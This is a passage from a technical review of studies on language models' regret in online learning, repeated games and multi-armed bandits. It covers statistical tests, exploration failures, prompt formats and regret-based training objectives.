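The trend test can also fail a good learner. If a player's total regret runs 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 and so on, it never exceeds 2, but the average falls in only about one round in three. The test's p-values also need care, because they are calculated as if each rise or fall were an independent coin flip, although successive averages share almost all their data. Park and colleagues themselves describe the trend test as a weaker substitute for testing whether average regret converges to zero. Their regression uses the logarithm of regret, which is undefined when regret is negative. They enter −10 for the logarithm in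 those rounds, as if regret had been about 0.00005, and a few such entries can greatly change the slope of the fitted line.

The longest games lasted 500 rounds, and GPT-4o saw only each action's running total payoff. The table lists the fitted exponents, and its last column shows the trend test's p-value for GPT-4o.

| Losses | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularized-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader | GPT-4o, trend p-value |
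|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Sine trend | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Park and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o still had sublinear regret, though it did worse than the benchmarks, with the highest exponent of the three on every kind of sequence. A player with an exponent of 0.85 needs about 100 times as many rounds to halve its average regret, compared with about six times as many at 0.60.

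The fitted exponents of 0.83 to 0.86 don't establish that the regret was sublinear, because linear regret can produce similar values. Regret of 0.5t + 5, a steady loss of half a point per round, gives a fitted exponent of about 0.84 over 500 rounds. On the sine trend, the exponent is low but the p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, so the two tests conflict.

The researchers also report a p-value for each exponent. In a standard regression, this tests whether the exponent differs from 0, but the question here is whether it is below 1. The p-value for GPT-4o on the linear trend was 0.5, so that exponent estimate is very unreliable.

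The comparison with the benchmarks is more informative than either test, because all three players faced the same kinds of losses and were scored in the same way. By that comparison, GPT-4 did about as well as a tuned no-regret rule in short games, and GPT-4o did worse in 500-round games with running totals.

### Playing against other models

In the repeated games, several models played each other, so each player's payoffs depended on the others' choices. Park and colleagues used six kinds of two-player game, including a prisoner's dilemma and a game with no stable pair of actions, and ran each 20 times. They also generated 50 three-player and 50 four-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 10.

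After each round, every model received the average payoff each of its actions would have earned, given the probabilities the others had chosen. It didn't see the others' moves. This feedback is more helpful than that in ordinary play, where a player sees the result of one random draw from the other players' strategies.

Regret appeared sublinear in every type of game and was lower than the benchmarks' in most of them. GPT-4 occasionally had negative regret. The later GPT-4 Turbo did as well or better. As in the single-player tests, it made no clear difference whether the prompt described the task as a game, a bandit problem or a general decision.

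Park and colleagues note that games can be less adversarial than arbitrary losses when the players follow particular learning rules. Their prisoner's dilemma is an extreme case, because defecting always earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, as in the earlier version of the game. A model that sees both payoffs after each round can reduce its regret by noticing that defecting always earns more and then defecting. But two models that both defect earn 2 points each per round, instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

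The researchers measured only external regret and left swap regret for future work. This makes little difference in the two-player games, which have two actions each.

### Losses that defeat the model

Follow-the-leader has high regret on a textbook sequence in which a cost of 10 alternates between two actions. On the same sequence, GPT-4 predicted the next cost from the alternation and had low regret. It could do so because its prompt listed the past costs in order.

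Park and colleagues then made the pattern harder to spot. In their noisy version, one action has a random loss between 9 and 10, the other has a loss of 25/t in round t, capped at 10, and the two swap every round. At first both losses are about the same, but the smaller one falls to 6.25 in round 4, 2.5 in round 10 and 1 in round 25. The alternation is therefore barely visible for several rounds before it becomes worth exploiting. A player who spots it can eventually keep losses very small. Follow-the-leader picks the action with the larger loss almost every time, because the action that just had the smaller loss has the lower total and is about to have the larger loss.

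GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both did badly over 20 runs. Neither test could reject linear regret, which is weak evidence by itself because failing to reject linear regret doesn't prove it. But the benchmark rules did clearly better on the same sequence.

The other failure is easier to analyse. An adversary sees the model's probabilities before setting the losses, then assigns a loss of 10 to the action the model favours and 0 to the other. If the model puts probability p on its favoured action, where p is at least one half, its expected loss in that round is 10p.

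We can work out the least regret this allows. The adversary charges exactly 10 per round to one action or the other, so after T rounds the totals for "always the first action" and "always the second action" add up to 10T. The cheaper of the two has therefore lost at most 5T. If p is the model's average probability on its favourite, the model has lost 10pT, so

R(T) ≥ 10pT − 5T

which is at least 10p − 5 per round. A model that gives its favourite 60% has regret of at least 1 per round, and one that gives it 80% has at least 3. Over 25 rounds, the cautious 80–20 split from the earlier example would produce regret of at least 75.

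This is a minimum, and the model reaches it only if its most likely action changes often enough for the adversary to penalise both actions equally. A model that gives the same action 60% probability in every round loses 6 points per round while the other action loses none, so its regret is 6 points per round.

A player has sublinear regret against this adversary only if its average p approaches one half as the game gets longer. A well-tuned Hedge does this. With losses between 0 and 10, its regret over T rounds is at most 10√(T ln 2 / 2), or about 29 over 25 rounds and 132 over 500. Its average probability on the favourite is therefore at most about 62% over 25 rounds and 53% over 500.

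A language model that states a clear preference whenever the record seems to support one will fail this test, even if its reasons are good. The standard prompt would make matters worse because it tells the model that its choices don't affect the rewards, when in this sequence they determine the rewards completely. These failures led Park and colleagues to propose training models directly on regret.

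### What the history looks like in the prompt

On a second sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, the way past losses are presented matters a lot. In this 500-round game, a loss of 10 alternates between the actions for the first 100 or 200 rounds, starting with the first action, and then falls on the first action for the remaining rounds. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 either the full list of past losses or only the running total for each action.

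When GPT-4 saw the full list, it predicted the alternation and had negative regret, well below that of the benchmark rules. It also adjusted after the pattern changed. When it saw only totals, its regret was much higher than the benchmark rules' regret.

The totals are misleading during the alternating phase. They are tied after every even round, and after every odd round the second action leads by 10 but then loses 10 in the next round. A player who always picks the action with the better total and breaks ties by a coin flip loses 7.5 points per round on average, compared with 5 for sticking to either action. Hedge uses the same totals but reacts only slightly to a lead of 10 if its step size is small.

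The reported p-value for the difference between the two formats is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁷, but it means little because the losses were fixed and the researchers had set the model to give nearly the same answer every time. The size of the difference is better evidence.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, studied the record of play more systematically, using a traffic game. Players repeatedly choose a route between two points, and a route gets slower as more players choose it. The game is a standard illustration of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow every driver's journey when each driver chooses the route that is best for them. The experiment repeats an earlier one in which human players approached the equilibrium after enough rounds.

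The researchers varied three features of the prompt, which gave eight combinations:

- It showed either the player's own past routes or everyone's.
- It reported either the payoff in each round or the regret, meaning how much more the best route would have earned.
- It contained either the full conversation, including the model's earlier answers, or a summary of past rounds, usually a table.

Play was closer to equilibrium, and players switched routes less often, when the prompt gave a summary, reported regret and showed less about other players. Other combinations led to large deviations from equilibrium, unstable play or both.

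Goodyear and colleagues relate the two kinds of feedback to two learning rules. Multiplicative weights, or Hedge, needs full information, while EXP3, the usual version of Hedge for bandit feedback, needs only what the payoff prompt provides. The regret prompt falls between full-information and bandit feedback. With two routes, a positive regret means the other route was better, but with three or more, it alone doesn't identify the best one.

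Regret feedback may help because it does part of the calculation for the model. A model that sees only a payoff of 60 has to work out whether that was good, given how many players took each route.

The harm from information about other players is harder to explain. Standard no-regret rules don't need that information, since other players' actions affect them only through payoffs. One plausible reason is that identical models draw the same conclusions from it. If 13 of 18 players took one route, all 18 may see that the other was less crowded and take it in the next round.

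The preference for summaries is compatible with the result on running totals, because the two studies use "summary" differently. Goodyear and colleagues class the prompts from the 2024 study as summaries because they present past rounds compactly instead of replaying a conversation. A table of every past round drops the model's old reasoning but keeps the order of events, while running totals drop both. Both results favour a compact list of individual rounds, at least when the order might matter.

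### Why would a text predictor behave like a no-regret learner?

No one trained GPT-4 to minimize regret. Park and colleagues offer an explanation for its behavior based on how people make decisions and how models learn from what people write.

Economists often model people's choices with quantal response, in which a person picks the action that looks best after some random error. The person picks better actions more often, but not always. Park and colleagues extend this to a person who has seen a series of losses and picks the action with the lowest total loss plus noise. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, a no-regret rule when the noise has the right size.

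They then ask when training on text would produce this behaviour. In their example, the data never include a person's true preferences among films. The text records how often the person clicked on each film, which is imperfect evidence of those preferences. It then gives the person's survey answer naming a favourite. To learn to predict that answer from the clicks, a model has to estimate which film is the favourite.

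Suppose each action's hidden loss is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ, and each recorded loss equals the hidden one plus independent normal noise of the same size. After t records, the best estimate of an action's hidden loss is its total recorded loss divided by t + 1, and the error in that estimate has standard deviation σ/√(t + 1). The probability that an action is the best is the probability that its total is lowest after we add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ√(t + 1) to each total. A model that predicts the survey answers perfectly must give each action that probability.

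For example, suppose σ is 2 and one of two actions leads by 8.5 points after eight rounds. The noise on each total has a standard deviation of 6, so the leader gets a probability of about 84%. If the average gap per round stays the same for 80 rounds, the leader's probability exceeds 99.9%.

The model is trained only on situations in which the hidden losses never change. Yet the rule it learns has low regret against any sequence of losses, because the guarantee for follow-the-perturbed-leader doesn't depend on how the losses are generated. If the model always chose the most likely favourite, instead of choosing each action with its predicted probability, it would be playing follow-the-leader and would lose the guarantee.

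The basic version of the argument assumes normally distributed preferences and noise, survey answers that always name the truly best action, and a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly and trained until it does. Park and colleagues relax some of these assumptions, for instance by allowing other distributions of preferences. They also acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for models such as GPT-4, whose training data the developers haven't disclosed.

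Their simpler argument is that a model that closely copies the people who wrote its training text will have about the same regret as they do. But the proof's allowance for copying errors grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a model with any fixed error could have linear regret even if the people it copied had none.

To check the main explanation, the researchers estimated the noise levels from GPT-4's choices and used the fitted rule to predict its regret in new cases. The predictions were close on the four ordinary kinds of sequence but failed on the sequences where GPT-4 did badly. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 can imitate this kind of decision-making but doesn't always do so.

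The theory also doesn't explain GPT-4's best results well. Follow-the-perturbed-leader uses only total losses, so it can't detect an alternating pattern, and it would do equally well with a list of losses or a running total. GPT-4 did detect the pattern, and its regret differed dramatically between the two formats. The fitted rule therefore describes GPT-4 only on sequences where GPT-4 neither detects a pattern nor faces an adversary. Those are also the easiest sequences, where many different rules would have similar regret.

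### Can reasoning replace a regret guarantee?

A player who can work out what the others are doing may not need a rule that works against every opponent. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language models can reach stable play by doing this, without special training. The paper uses Nash equilibrium as its benchmark and doesn't report regret.

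The argument comes from an older theory of Bayesian learning in games. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's whole strategy, such as "cooperates until betrayed, then defects for three rounds". After each move, the player rules out the strategies that don't fit or treats them as less likely. If its initial beliefs gave some probability to the true course of play, its predictions eventually become accurate. Players who respond well to accurate predictions end up near an equilibrium.

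The older theory assumed that players always choose the best response to their full beliefs, which language models don't do. Kang instead has each player draw one strategy at random from its current beliefs and play a best response to it. As evidence accumulates, each player's beliefs put nearly all their weight on the true strategy or on others that call for the same response, so the random draw has little effect on play. Kang proves that play then comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

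This guarantee assumes more about the opponent than a regret guarantee does. Hedge has low regret against any sequence of moves, whereas Kang's players need a finite list of possible strategies that includes the opponent's actual one, and they need to be able to tell the listed strategies apart well enough to respond correctly. The theorem also doesn't bound the number of rounds the process takes.

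Kang's assumptions also exclude games in which every player does worse against a best reply by committing to one action than by randomizing, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In matching pennies, a player who commits to one side of the coin gets −1 against a best reply, while a player who randomizes evenly gets 0. Predictable play hurts a player most in these games, so a regret guarantee is most useful there.

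Kang tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a seller chooses the quality of a product at the same time as a buyer decides whether to buy it. Two copies played each other for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each game. There were three versions of the player:

- The direct version chose an action from the rules and history, with the model's reasoning mode switched off.
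- The predict-then-act version first guessed the opponent's next move and then chose its own.
- The posterior-sampling version asked the model to name the opponent's strategy from a list, then simulated several possible replies and chose the one with the highest value.

The scores below give the share of rounds 190 to 200 in which the players' actions matched an equilibrium.

| Version | Any equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium named in the prompt | The same, with payoffs hidden and noisy |
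|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict-then-act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Posterior sampling | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is an easy standard, because both mutual defection and mutual cooperation meet it in the prisoner's dilemma. The other two columns are more demanding, but the prompts helped the players a good deal by describing one cooperative strategy in detail and telling each player to expect the other to follow it. The players were also copies of the same system, and the list of strategies suited the theorem's assumptions. The results show that a model can carry out a long-term plan when it has the right list of strategies and a simulator to compare replies, but not that it would find the plan by itself or cope with an opponent whose strategy isn't on the list.

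Equilibrium scores also don't measure regret. As with tit-for-tat, a player who keeps cooperating with an opponent who would retaliate has high external regret. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, that regret is 2 per round, since each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and a lone defector earns 5. In the seller's game, the seller earns 3 for a good product and would earn 4 for a bad one that the buyer still bought, so its regret is 1 per round. The most successful player therefore has linear external regret in these games because it follows the intended plan.

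## Do language models have low regret when they see only their own payoff?

When a player sees only its own payoff, language models that have not been trained for the task usually do worse than standard learning rules, mainly because they stop exploring too soon. They do well when one action is much better than the rest, when payoffs have little noise, or when a program outside the model does the calculation. Most of the evidence comes from multi-armed bandits, in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions (the "arms") with unknown average payoffs that usually stay fixed.

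### Why a player has to try actions that look worse

Suppose action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise pays nothing. B is better by 0.1 per round on average. A greedy player tries each action once and then always picks the one with the higher average so far. In 40% of games, B pays nothing on its first try and the greedy player never goes back to it. A later bad run can also push B's average below 0.5, with the same result. In an endless game, the greedy player gets stuck on A with probability two thirds, and from then on it earns 0.1 less per round on average than it would by playing B.

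With full information, the player would soon correct the mistake, but under bandit feedback it can do so only by choosing B again, even though B looks worse. A player that explores too much, trying the worse action in a fixed share of rounds, also has linear regret.

Upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule for balancing exploration and exploitation, adds a bonus to each action's average payoff and plays the action with the highest sum. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a bonus of √(log t / n), where t is the round and n is how often the player has tried the action. Suppose that by round 100 a player has tried one action 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.4. The sums are 0.84 and 0.88, so UCB plays the second action despite its lower average.

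Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each action's possible average payoff, draws one value from each distribution and plays the action with the highest draw. Actions that have been tried only a few times have wide distributions, so they sometimes get the highest draw.

### How average reward hides failures

Suppose two actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. One player picks an action immediately and never switches, and its pick is the better action in 75% of games. Another player alternates between the two actions for 60 rounds and then always plays the better one.

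| Player | Average regret after 100 rounds | Average regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Settles immediately | 5 | 50 |
| Alternates, then settles | 6 | 6 |

After 100 rounds the hasty player looks slightly better, but in a quarter of its games it loses 0.2 per round forever. Its median regret doesn't show this, because it has no regret in most games.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses measures that reveal poor exploration in short games. A suffix failure occurs when the player never chooses the best action again after some round. The paper reports the share of runs in which the player never chose the best action in the second half. Such a player is unlikely to recover in a longer game, since it gets no new evidence about the action it has abandoned.

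Greedy frequency is the share of rounds in which the player picks an action with the highest average payoff so far. It is harder to interpret, because good learning rules are greedy most of the time, and a player can ignore both the best action and its own record.

### GPT-4 in 2024

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main problem, one of five actions gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others did so with probability 0.4. They varied the prompt in five ways, including whether it hinted at the need to explore and whether it asked the model to reason first. These are some of the results for GPT-4 over 100 rounds, with 10 runs per prompt and 1,000 for each benchmark rule. Reward is scaled so that 0 is the average for a worse action and 1 is the average for the best one.

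| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | Greedy frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 62% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, asked for probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4, the prompt that worked | 0.47 | 0% | 69% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB, although it abandoned the best action in half its runs. In games of 500 rounds, it did so in more than 60% of runs, and its reward fell well behind UCB's. When the prompt asked for probabilities, GPT-4 did not abandon the best action, but it kept spreading its choices too evenly.

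The prompt that worked hinted at the need to explore, gave the number of tries and average payoff for each action, and asked the model to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed with every prompt. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested the successful prompt in 40 more runs of 200 rounds each. They found suffix failures in 3% of runs, and in 12% when they replaced the summary with a raw list of past rounds.

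They conclude that GPT-4 needs someone else to summarize the history, which may be hard in more complicated problems. But 12% and 3% of 40 runs are about five runs and one run, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence that GPT-4 could explore with this prompt is stronger than the evidence that it needed the summary.

### Do newer models explore more?

Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each send an arithmetic question to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. The two agents answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. All three models tended to pick one agent within a few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored more than the others but still far less than UCB.

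This prompt was much like the one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024, with a summary, a request to reason and a reminder that a rarely tried agent may be underexplored. It also included a statement that an agent with a higher success rate was probably more reliable, which may explain some of the difference.

The size of the payoff gap also matters. With a gap of 0.1, a player loses at most 5 points on average in 50 rounds, and even a careful player can't reliably identify the better agent. If it tried each agent 25 times, the worse one would do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. Early commitment is therefore a bad sign for longer games, but it loses few points in this one. Choi and colleagues found a more serious problem with Qwen, which often sent nearly every question to the worse agent even when the success rates were 0.1 and 0.5. That loses about 20 points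 in 50 rounds.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found the same rigidity in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The models chose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, with 200 runs per condition. When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models almost always started with X, the first option in the prompt. With randomness at its lowest setting, the model chose the same planet in at least 80% of rounds in at least 90% of runs. This caused no regret, though, because the two planets were equally good.

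When the two planets gave rewards 75% and 25% of the time, the models chose the better one in 95–98% of rounds, and their average regret was only about 1 to 2.5 points. But the better planet was X, which the models already preferred, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done if Y had been better. Wang and colleagues also limited each answer to one character, which left no room for reasoning, and they didn't compare the models with UCB or Thompson sampling.

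Reasoning seems to help. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the models explored uncertain actions about as much as people did in a 10-round game with two actions. Even without reasoning, they had about the same regret as people, but the game was easy. The two actions' average payoffs differed so much, compared with the noise, that a player who tried each action once and then kept the one that gave the higher payoff would choose the better action about 90% of the time.

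*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for a small model. Qwen3-4B chose the better of two slot machines in 89.2% of rounds in 25-round games, while Thompson sampling chose the best machine 51.1% of the time and UCB 47.6%. But random choice scored only 31.8%, when it should score 50% with two machines. Averaging over games with two, three, four and five machines would give about 32%, so the benchmarks probably faced harder games than the model did. The better machine was also always number 2, so a model biased toward answering "2" would score very well.

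### Telling the model to explore

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested two versions of an instruction on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. Both told the model to earn as much as possible, one by choosing the action most likely to succeed and the other by finding out which action that was. The second version reduced regret in games with three and five actions, where models given the first often settled early on a worse action.

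In two-action games, GPT-4 with the better prompt was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed by 0.4 or more, but not when they differed by 0.2. This fits the 2024 results, in which GPT-4 also did much better on an easier problem with a difference of 0.5.

A model can choose badly because it lacks a strategy for exploring or because it miscalculates. Choi and colleagues separated the two problems by giving Qwen2.5-7B different amounts of help in choosing between two agents with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. They counted a run as locked in if the model chose the worse agent in most of the last ten rounds.

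| Help given to the model | Locked in to the worse agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| The usual prompt | 50% | 20.0 |
| The UCB formula | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB chooses without the model | 0% | 9.8 |

A regret of 20 at 0.2 per wrong choice means 100 wrong choices, so these games must have been longer than the 50 rounds in the main experiment. The formula only partly solved the problem, and the model did about as well as UCB once it no longer had to do the arithmetic. Models that can run code could do this calculation themselves, but Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

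### The names of the actions

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) shows that the names of actions affect language models' choices, whereas UCB and Thompson sampling ignore them. Three models chose among three actions with fixed payoffs of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each action once was enough to find the best. The prompt was based on one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024.

The table shows regret as a share of the worst possible regret. In one condition, the names were random strings of letters and digits. In the others, they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and either matched the payoffs or had the top and bottom names swapped.

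| Player | Random names | Accurate names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB with random names, but Qwen3 and OLMo did nearly as badly as possible with swapped names. The swapped names affected Gemini less in this task, but its regret reached 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task with misleading descriptions. With only 10 runs per condition, small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.00 to 0.79.

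Warning the models that the names might mislead them, with or without an instruction to explore, usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were accurate. The size of the effect varied a lot between models and tasks. The models also explored much more after negative payoffs than after positive ones. Subtracting 100 from every payoff can change how a model plays, even though it doesn't change the best action or anyone's regret.

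In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that when there were too many actions to try, language models could use the actions' meaningful names to suggest promising candidates. The same models were worse than a simple linear regression at using past data to pick the best action.

### Adding randomness without training

The usual way to make a model's answers more varied is to raise its temperature, which makes less likely words more probable. How much this helps depends on how confident the model is. If the model gives one of two answers a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 reduces that only to about 97%. A probability of 80% would fall to about 67%.

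This may explain why studies disagree about temperature. Wang and colleagues found that raising it did little to make the models' choices less rigid in most settings. Gemini at a temperature of 2 was an exception, but it switched so often that its reward fell from about 74 to 50 when one planet was better. In Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino's *DORA Explorer* (2026), by contrast, a high temperature helped the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B a great deal.

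Gurjar and colleagues also propose DORA, a decoding method that requires no training. The model lists several actions, and DORA scores each one by how probable and consistent its wording is under the model. It then draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). In the bandit test, λ rose from 0 to 40. At 0 every listed action is equally likely, and at 40 an action that scores 0.1 below another is about 2% as likely.

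The results below are for Llama over 500 rounds. Judging from the reported figures, the best action paid about 0.2 more per round than the others, so regret could be at most about 100.

| Player | Regret | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% |
| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
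| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% |

DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but avoiding suffix failures doesn't establish sublinear regret. A model at a fixed high temperature may keep choosing worse actions at a steady rate. DORA's schedule lengthens in proportion to the game, so a game twice as long has about twice as many exploratory rounds. Its regret will double too, unless the model's scores separate the actions better in longer games.

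### What changes when the payoffs come from another player

These results matter most for repeated games with a hidden payoff table. Giving up on an action early is riskier against another player, because the action's average payoff can change.

Zhang and colleagues tested language models in a 300-round game with four actions whose average payoffs drifted at random. Reasoning reduced the models' regret, in some cases to about the human level, but the models explored less effectively than people, who had the lowest regret overall. A strategic opponent would be harder still to play against, because it can choose when to change its play.

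Suppose an opponent gives the agent a payoff of 1 each time it takes a certain action for 20 rounds, then gives it 0. If the agent remembers another action that averaged 0.5 and follows the highest average, it will stay for another 20 rounds. A model that rarely switches after a loss could stay longer. In Wang and colleagues' test with one better planet, DeepSeek at its lowest randomness setting switched after about 2% of losses. If that rate held in a game, it would take about 50 losses to switch.

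Matching UCB or Thompson sampling wouldn't make an agent safe either, because their usual guarantees assume that average payoffs stay fixed. UCB is also deterministic apart from tie-breaking, so an opponent who knows the rule and the history can predict its next action. The bandit version of Hedge is a better benchmark for games because its guarantee also covers payoffs chosen by an opponent.

Choi and colleagues studied groups of agents that learn from each other, in which each agent repeatedly picks another to consult on a question. Prompting the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked worse than picking at random. It worked better to have a separate program choose, using an algorithm related to UCB. Their proof that this program has low regret assumes a fixed linear relationship between the features it measures and the payoff. The agents were also trying to answer questions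 correctly, not to exploit each other.

Names are also a problem in experiments on games. "Cooperate" and "defect" have strong associations, so a model's choices in a prisoner's dilemma may partly reflect the words and not the payoffs. Researchers can check this by giving the actions random names, changing their order in the prompt, and adding a constant to every payoff. None of these changes affects the game, so a no-regret learner's guarantee would still hold.

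## Can training lower a model's regret?

Because GPT-4 did badly against an adversary that always penalised its favourite action, Park and colleagues trained models directly to minimise regret. Their networks were tiny and worked with numbers instead of text, but they did about as well as a tuned no-regret rule, even against that adversary, which their training had not included. In later studies, training lowered language models' regret on bandits and similar tasks. Most of those tasks had no opponent, though, and some models abandoned the best action more often after training.

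### Turning regret into a training objective

Most training needs correct answers to copy. Regret doesn't, because it depends only on the probabilities the model chose and the losses it then faced. The ideal objective would be the model's highest regret over every possible sequence of losses, but finding the worst sequence after each small change to the weights is too hard. Park and colleagues approximate it in four steps:

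1. Draw N sequences of losses at random.
2. Show the model the losses so far in each sequence and record its probabilities for the next round.
3. Compute the model's regret on each sequence, R_1 to R_N.
4. Average these regrets, giving the larger ones more weight, and adjust the model to lower the average.

They call the result regret-loss. For a model with weights θ, it is

L(θ) = E[ Σ_j h(R_j) · f(R_j, k) / Σ_j f(R_j, k) ]

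where both sums run over the N sequences. The function f sets how much each sequence counts, for example f = exp(kR), and h can be the square of the regret. Suppose the regrets on three sequences are 1, 2 and 3, and h leaves them unchanged. Their plain average is 2. With f = exp(kR), the weighted average is 2.58 for k = 1 and 2.99 for k = 5, close to the maximum of 3. As N and k grow without limit, the formula approaches the worst case over all sequences.

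The values Park and colleagues used in practice were far from that limit. They compared settings with N of 1, 2 and 4 and k of 1 and 2. With N = 1 the weights cancel, so the objective is the average of h(R) over random sequences.

Even so, the squared version of this average encourages sensible play. When losses are independent across rounds and average zero, no rule can predict them, so every strategy has the same expected regret. Squaring still separates good strategies from bad ones, because it gives more weight to a few very high regrets than to many moderate ones. Regret is highest when one action happens to do far better than the rest, and a player can limit it by shifting toward whichever action is ahead.

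### A single attention layer becomes a no-regret rule

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are built from attention layers. In the simplified layer that Park and colleagues analyse, each past loss vector ℓ_i gets a weight w(ℓ_i), and the layer adds up the results:

output = Σ_i w(ℓ_i) · (Vℓ_i + v)

Training sets the matrix V, the vector v and the numbers that determine w. Park and colleagues prove that when squared regret is as low as this layer can make it, v is zero and the weight is the same for every past round. The output then depends only on the total of the past losses. If the losses of different actions are uncorrelated, limiting the size of this output gives exactly follow-the-regularized-leader with a squared penalty, even though the training objective doesn't specify that rule.

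The proof covers a player who picks a point inside a ball, and the step that limits the output comes after training. A player in an ordinary game must pick probabilities, and for that case Park and colleagues had only a conjecture and some numerical support.

The networks in the main experiments had one or four layers, with one attention head (one set of attention weights) per layer. On random losses, both sizes did about as well as follow-the-regularized-leader and GPT-4. After training on sequences with trends, they did better than those two baselines on losses with a linear trend.

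GPT-4 still had lower regret in random games with two, three and four players. Park and colleagues suggest that better rules than follow-the-regularized-leader may exist for games, where the losses that opponents cause can be less adversarial than arbitrary ones.

The trained networks did much better than GPT-4 on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed, and about as well as follow-the-regularized-leader. This is good evidence of transfer, because the networks were trained on randomly drawn losses, which don't react to the player's probabilities as the adversary's losses do. In theory, such transfer can happen because a network that has learned to implement follow-the-regularized-leader has that rule's guarantee against any sequence, however narrow its training was. But the proof covers only the single-layer network, so the experiment is the only evidence for the four-layer one.

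### Probabilities and swap regret

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) covers the missing case, in which the player chooses probabilities. Its training objective includes the function that turns scores into probabilities. The paper proves that this objective has a stationary point at which the layer computes smoothed fictitious play, also known as Hedge. The step size is on the order of 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, for games of T rounds.

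A stationary point is a setting of the weights where small changes make no first-order difference to the objective. Training could stop there or elsewhere. Park and Ozdaglar prove that one such point is a local minimum among versions of Hedge with different step sizes. They don't prove that it is the best setting overall or that training reaches it.

They therefore trained the layer from random starting weights on 20-round games with three actions. The trained layer was close to Hedge with a step size of 0.45. On average, matching Hedge exactly would have meant moving only 2.7% of the probability between actions.

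That step size suits a 20-round game. But a trained layer has one fixed step size, and Hedge with a fixed step size has linear regret in the long run. In matching pennies against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, a step size of 0.45 loses about 0.21 points per round, or about 211 points over 1,000 rounds. No-regret learning by this method would therefore require training a new network for each game length.

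Another drawback of learning to play Hedge is that, in some games, an opponent that plans ahead can earn more than the Stackelberg value. Low swap regret prevents this, so Park and Ozdaglar also train on swap regret.

Their second network follows the Blum–Mansour construction and has one attention head for each action. The head for action A determines what to play when the player was going to play A. Suppose this head keeps A with probability 0.9 and switches to B with probability 0.1, while the head for B switches to A with probability 0.3 and keeps B with probability 0.7. The network then plays the mixture that these replacements leave unchanged, 75% A and 25% B. Each head learns from the losses multiplied by the probability that the network plays that head's action. If the losses were 4 for A and 8 for B, the head for A would learn from losses of 3 and 6, and the head for B from losses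 of 1 and 2.

Park and Ozdaglar prove that the swap-regret objective has a stationary point where each head runs Hedge and the whole network runs the Blum–Mansour algorithm.

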